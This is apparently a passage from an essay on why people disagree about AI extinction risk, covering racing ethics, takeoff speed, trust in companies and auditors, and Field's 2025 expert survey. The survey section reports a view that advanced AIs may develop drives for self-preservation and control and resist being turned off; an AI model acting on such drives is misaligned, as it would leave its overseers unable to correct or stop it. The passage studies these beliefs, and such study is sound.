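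Suppose a careful company would reduce the risk of extinction from 30% to 28% by joining the race. People who judge only by consequences should want it to join, while people with an absolute rule against building such AI should not. Mowshowitz's rule has an exception, so his answer depends on whether a 2-point reduction is a good enough reason. If he would accept a reduction from 30% to 5%, forecasts matter to him too, but he demands a larger benefit.

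A practical reason to demand a larger benefit is that the people estimating it are often the ones who want to build the AI. Wishful thinking could easily produce an estimate of 2 points, but it is less likely to produce an estimate of 25 points that outsiders also find convincing.

People can also give the same estimate and respond to it very differently. *Are you not rationalists* rebukes people who put the chance of an AI disaster at 20%, expect utopia otherwise and do nothing to prevent it. It calls even a 5% chance unacceptable. But someone who refuses to accept a risk still has to ask what else they could do, because if AI arrives whether or not they join in, their refusal doesn't reduce the risk to zero.

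### Trust in small groups

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has a different objection to Plan C, Alexander's backup plan for careful companies to race ahead and then pause to make their AI safe. He finds the plan far more thoughtful than a crudely nationalistic tweet by an American entrepreneur, but thinks both amount to the same plan: powerful AI is dangerous, we are the good guys, and so we should build it first.

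Buterin takes his standard from Alexander's own older essays. In one, Alexander distinguished weapons that work better for people who are right, such as logical debate, from weapons that work equally well for anyone, such as violence. Debate favors people who are right because good arguments are easier to make for true claims. Buterin thinks people should act in ways that would improve the world if everyone did the same. Plan C fails this test because every group that thinks itself responsible could use it to justify racing.

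He thinks AI circles in the San Francisco Bay Area have moved from "large-coalition" to "small-coalition" thinking, which relies on a few people with the right views winning. He suspects that in a typical conflict, both sides have equally good reasons to believe they are right. He says he has only medium confidence in all this.

Alexander answers, in a passage Pace quotes, that he also prefers bargaining but doesn't think the better side should surrender if bargaining fails. He votes for the Democrats as the lesser of two evils, wouldn't ask Ukraine to stop fighting, and stays on Twitter so that bad people don't dominate it.

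Pace replies with an analogy in which Mexican drug cartels are preparing to overthrow the government, and a militia plans to overthrow it first, arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. Pace asks whether a government that has stopped the cartels should reward the militia or arrest it too. The militia may be sincere, but everyone else has to trust it to give up power afterwards. Ukraine's army, by contrast, fights for an elected government. The analogies differ in whether the people taking the risk have any right to take it, which Jacob Coxon also questioned when he left Anthropic.

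This dispute also involves a scenario about how fast AIs improve. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers non-profit, Buterin explained that if every AI improves exponentially, the balance of power between them stays the same, but if growth is faster than exponential, a small lead widens. Suppose one AI starts with a capability level of 1.1 and another with 1.0. If both double every year, the first stays 10% ahead. But if each AI's growth rate per year at any moment equals the square of its current level, the first is 1.8 times as capable as the second after 0.8 years and 11 times as capable after 0.9.

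Growth like this strengthens both Alexander's case for having a careful company lead and Buterin's worry about the power that company would have over everyone else. So the two could agree completely about takeoff and still disagree about how far to trust the leading company.

### Caution and trust in institutions

Some disagreements come from temperament, meaning people's general habits of judgement. Caution is the easiest of these to quantify. Bostrom points out that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately, so he makes each extra year worth less than the one before. With a typical figure from health economics, a life of *L* years has a value proportional to *L* to the power of 0.74, so doubling its length makes it 1.67 times as good. This lowers the highest acceptable risk in his comparison between launching now and never from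 97% to 93%. A much more cautious person, with a power of 0.2, could agree on all the facts and still have a limit of 51%.

Trust in institutions also affects which strategy people support. Buterin once donated a large sum to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence under present conditions. CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI's Push on AI Safety* reports that he now worries that large campaigns to regulate AI might backfire by making governments more authoritarian or by turning people around the world against the cause. So he distrusts both companies that race to build AI first and large political movements to control it. Someone who trusts governments more could accept his forecasts about AI and still support a pause enforced by law.

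People also differ in whether they take an inside view, reasoning from the details of the case, or an outside view, reasoning from how similar cases turned out. The sceptics in the forecasting study relied more on history, while the concerned participants relied more on theory. People can give reasons for choosing one approach over the other, so the difference isn't purely one of temperament. They can also argue about which cases to compare AI with. AI looks much less alarming when compared with earlier software than with the arrival of a more intelligent species.

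### Money, jobs and status

In September 2026 Dave Karpf, who has spent years criticising technology executives' manifestos, responded to Amodei's call for pacing in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026). Karpf accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but thinks it comes second to Amodei's commercial ambitions: "He is not worried enough to delay going public." Anthropic had just had two profitable quarters and was preparing to sell shares to the public.

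Karpf argues that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic, for example by requiring rivals to adopt tests that Anthropic already runs. He also doubts that outside evaluators working inside AI companies would stay independent. Governments require banks to have supervisors on site and back them up with fines. Karpf has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000. If evaluators are paid a fifth of what the staff beside them earn, he expects them to apply for jobs at the company. If they are paid the same as the staff, he expects the money to come from people invested in Anthropic.

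This is a strong argument against relying on voluntary evaluators, because the problem would remain even if Amodei were completely honest. It is a much weaker reason to reject pacing. A policy can benefit Anthropic and also reduce the risk of catastrophe, and Amodei's claim that faster progress leaves less time for safety work would be just as true or false if a competitor made it. Similarly, an AI company's sponsorship of Nicholas Decker's post doesn't weaken his argument that less careful companies would overtake a leader that stopped.

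Motives matter more when outsiders have to take someone's word. Suppose a company would call its model safe 95% of the time if it were safe and 60% of the time if it weren't. The company's assurance should then raise an outsider's estimate of the chance that the model is safe from 50% to only 61%. If an independent auditor would call a safe model safe 90% of the time and an unsafe one safe 20% of the time, the auditor's assurance should raise that estimate from 50% to 82%. This is why it mattered that Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence on how fast AI research was accelerating.

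Critics have interests too. A campaign group may raise more money when people are frightened, and a safety researcher's career depends on others thinking the problem is serious. Status can also influence people with no money at stake, since abandoning a view that your friends share is uncomfortable.

Acting against one's own interests is some evidence of sincerity, though sincere people can still be wrong about AI. Coxon left Anthropic before his shares had vested, and Anthropic later delayed training its next model. Karpf had predicted that Anthropic would revise its proposals when they got in its way, so the delay is slight evidence against his prediction.

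### What surveys of experts show

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists experts' estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe. They range from 0% for Yann LeCun, through about 50% for Geoffrey Hinton and Paul Christiano, to almost 100% for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Roman Yampolskiy. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) tried to find out why estimates differ so much. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers, and 111 took part. About 66% were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers.

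Field found two clusters of beliefs. One group saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to think that future AIs would have no goals of their own, that people could always turn them off, and that others exaggerated the risks. The other group saw AI as an uncontrollable agent and expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control. The table shows each group's average agreement with four statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

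| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Some AIs may have welfare we should care about | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |

The first three statements are about what AI will be like, and the last is about values. Field reports that views on AI welfare had little connection with people's other beliefs, which suggests that the two clusters differ mainly in their picture of AI. This fits Koçak and colleagues' study of podcast interviews, which traced far more disagreements to forecasts and causal claims than to values. Field also writes that support for AI welfare was similar across the groups, but in his figures safety researchers supported it noticeably more.

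Many respondents didn't know the basic arguments. Some 63% knew at most the name of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AIs with very different goals would all seek things like self-preservation. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight" (supervising AI as it becomes more capable than people), 15% thought we could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research.

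That may be true, but the evidence is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks are overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that belief. People who are already worried are also more likely to read about AI safety. Field recruited most of the safety researchers through the fellowship that supported his study, and people interested in the subject may have been more likely to reply.

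Field also gave each participant one of four short texts to read. Three were warnings about technology, and the fourth was a news article about AI that avoided the subject of extinction. Participants became slightly more worried on average, but the change was too small to rule out chance, and only 87 people got past this stage. This is a weak version of the third test, because reading for under five minutes is unlikely to change even an open-minded expert's mind.

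The survey also shows why the first test is hard to apply. Agreement with the statement that we can always turn AI off averaged 3.4 among people who wanted AGI soon and 1.8 among people who never wanted it. Respondents may have based their policy preference on that belief, or adopted the belief because it suited the policy they preferred. To find out, someone would have to survey the same people repeatedly and see which changes first.
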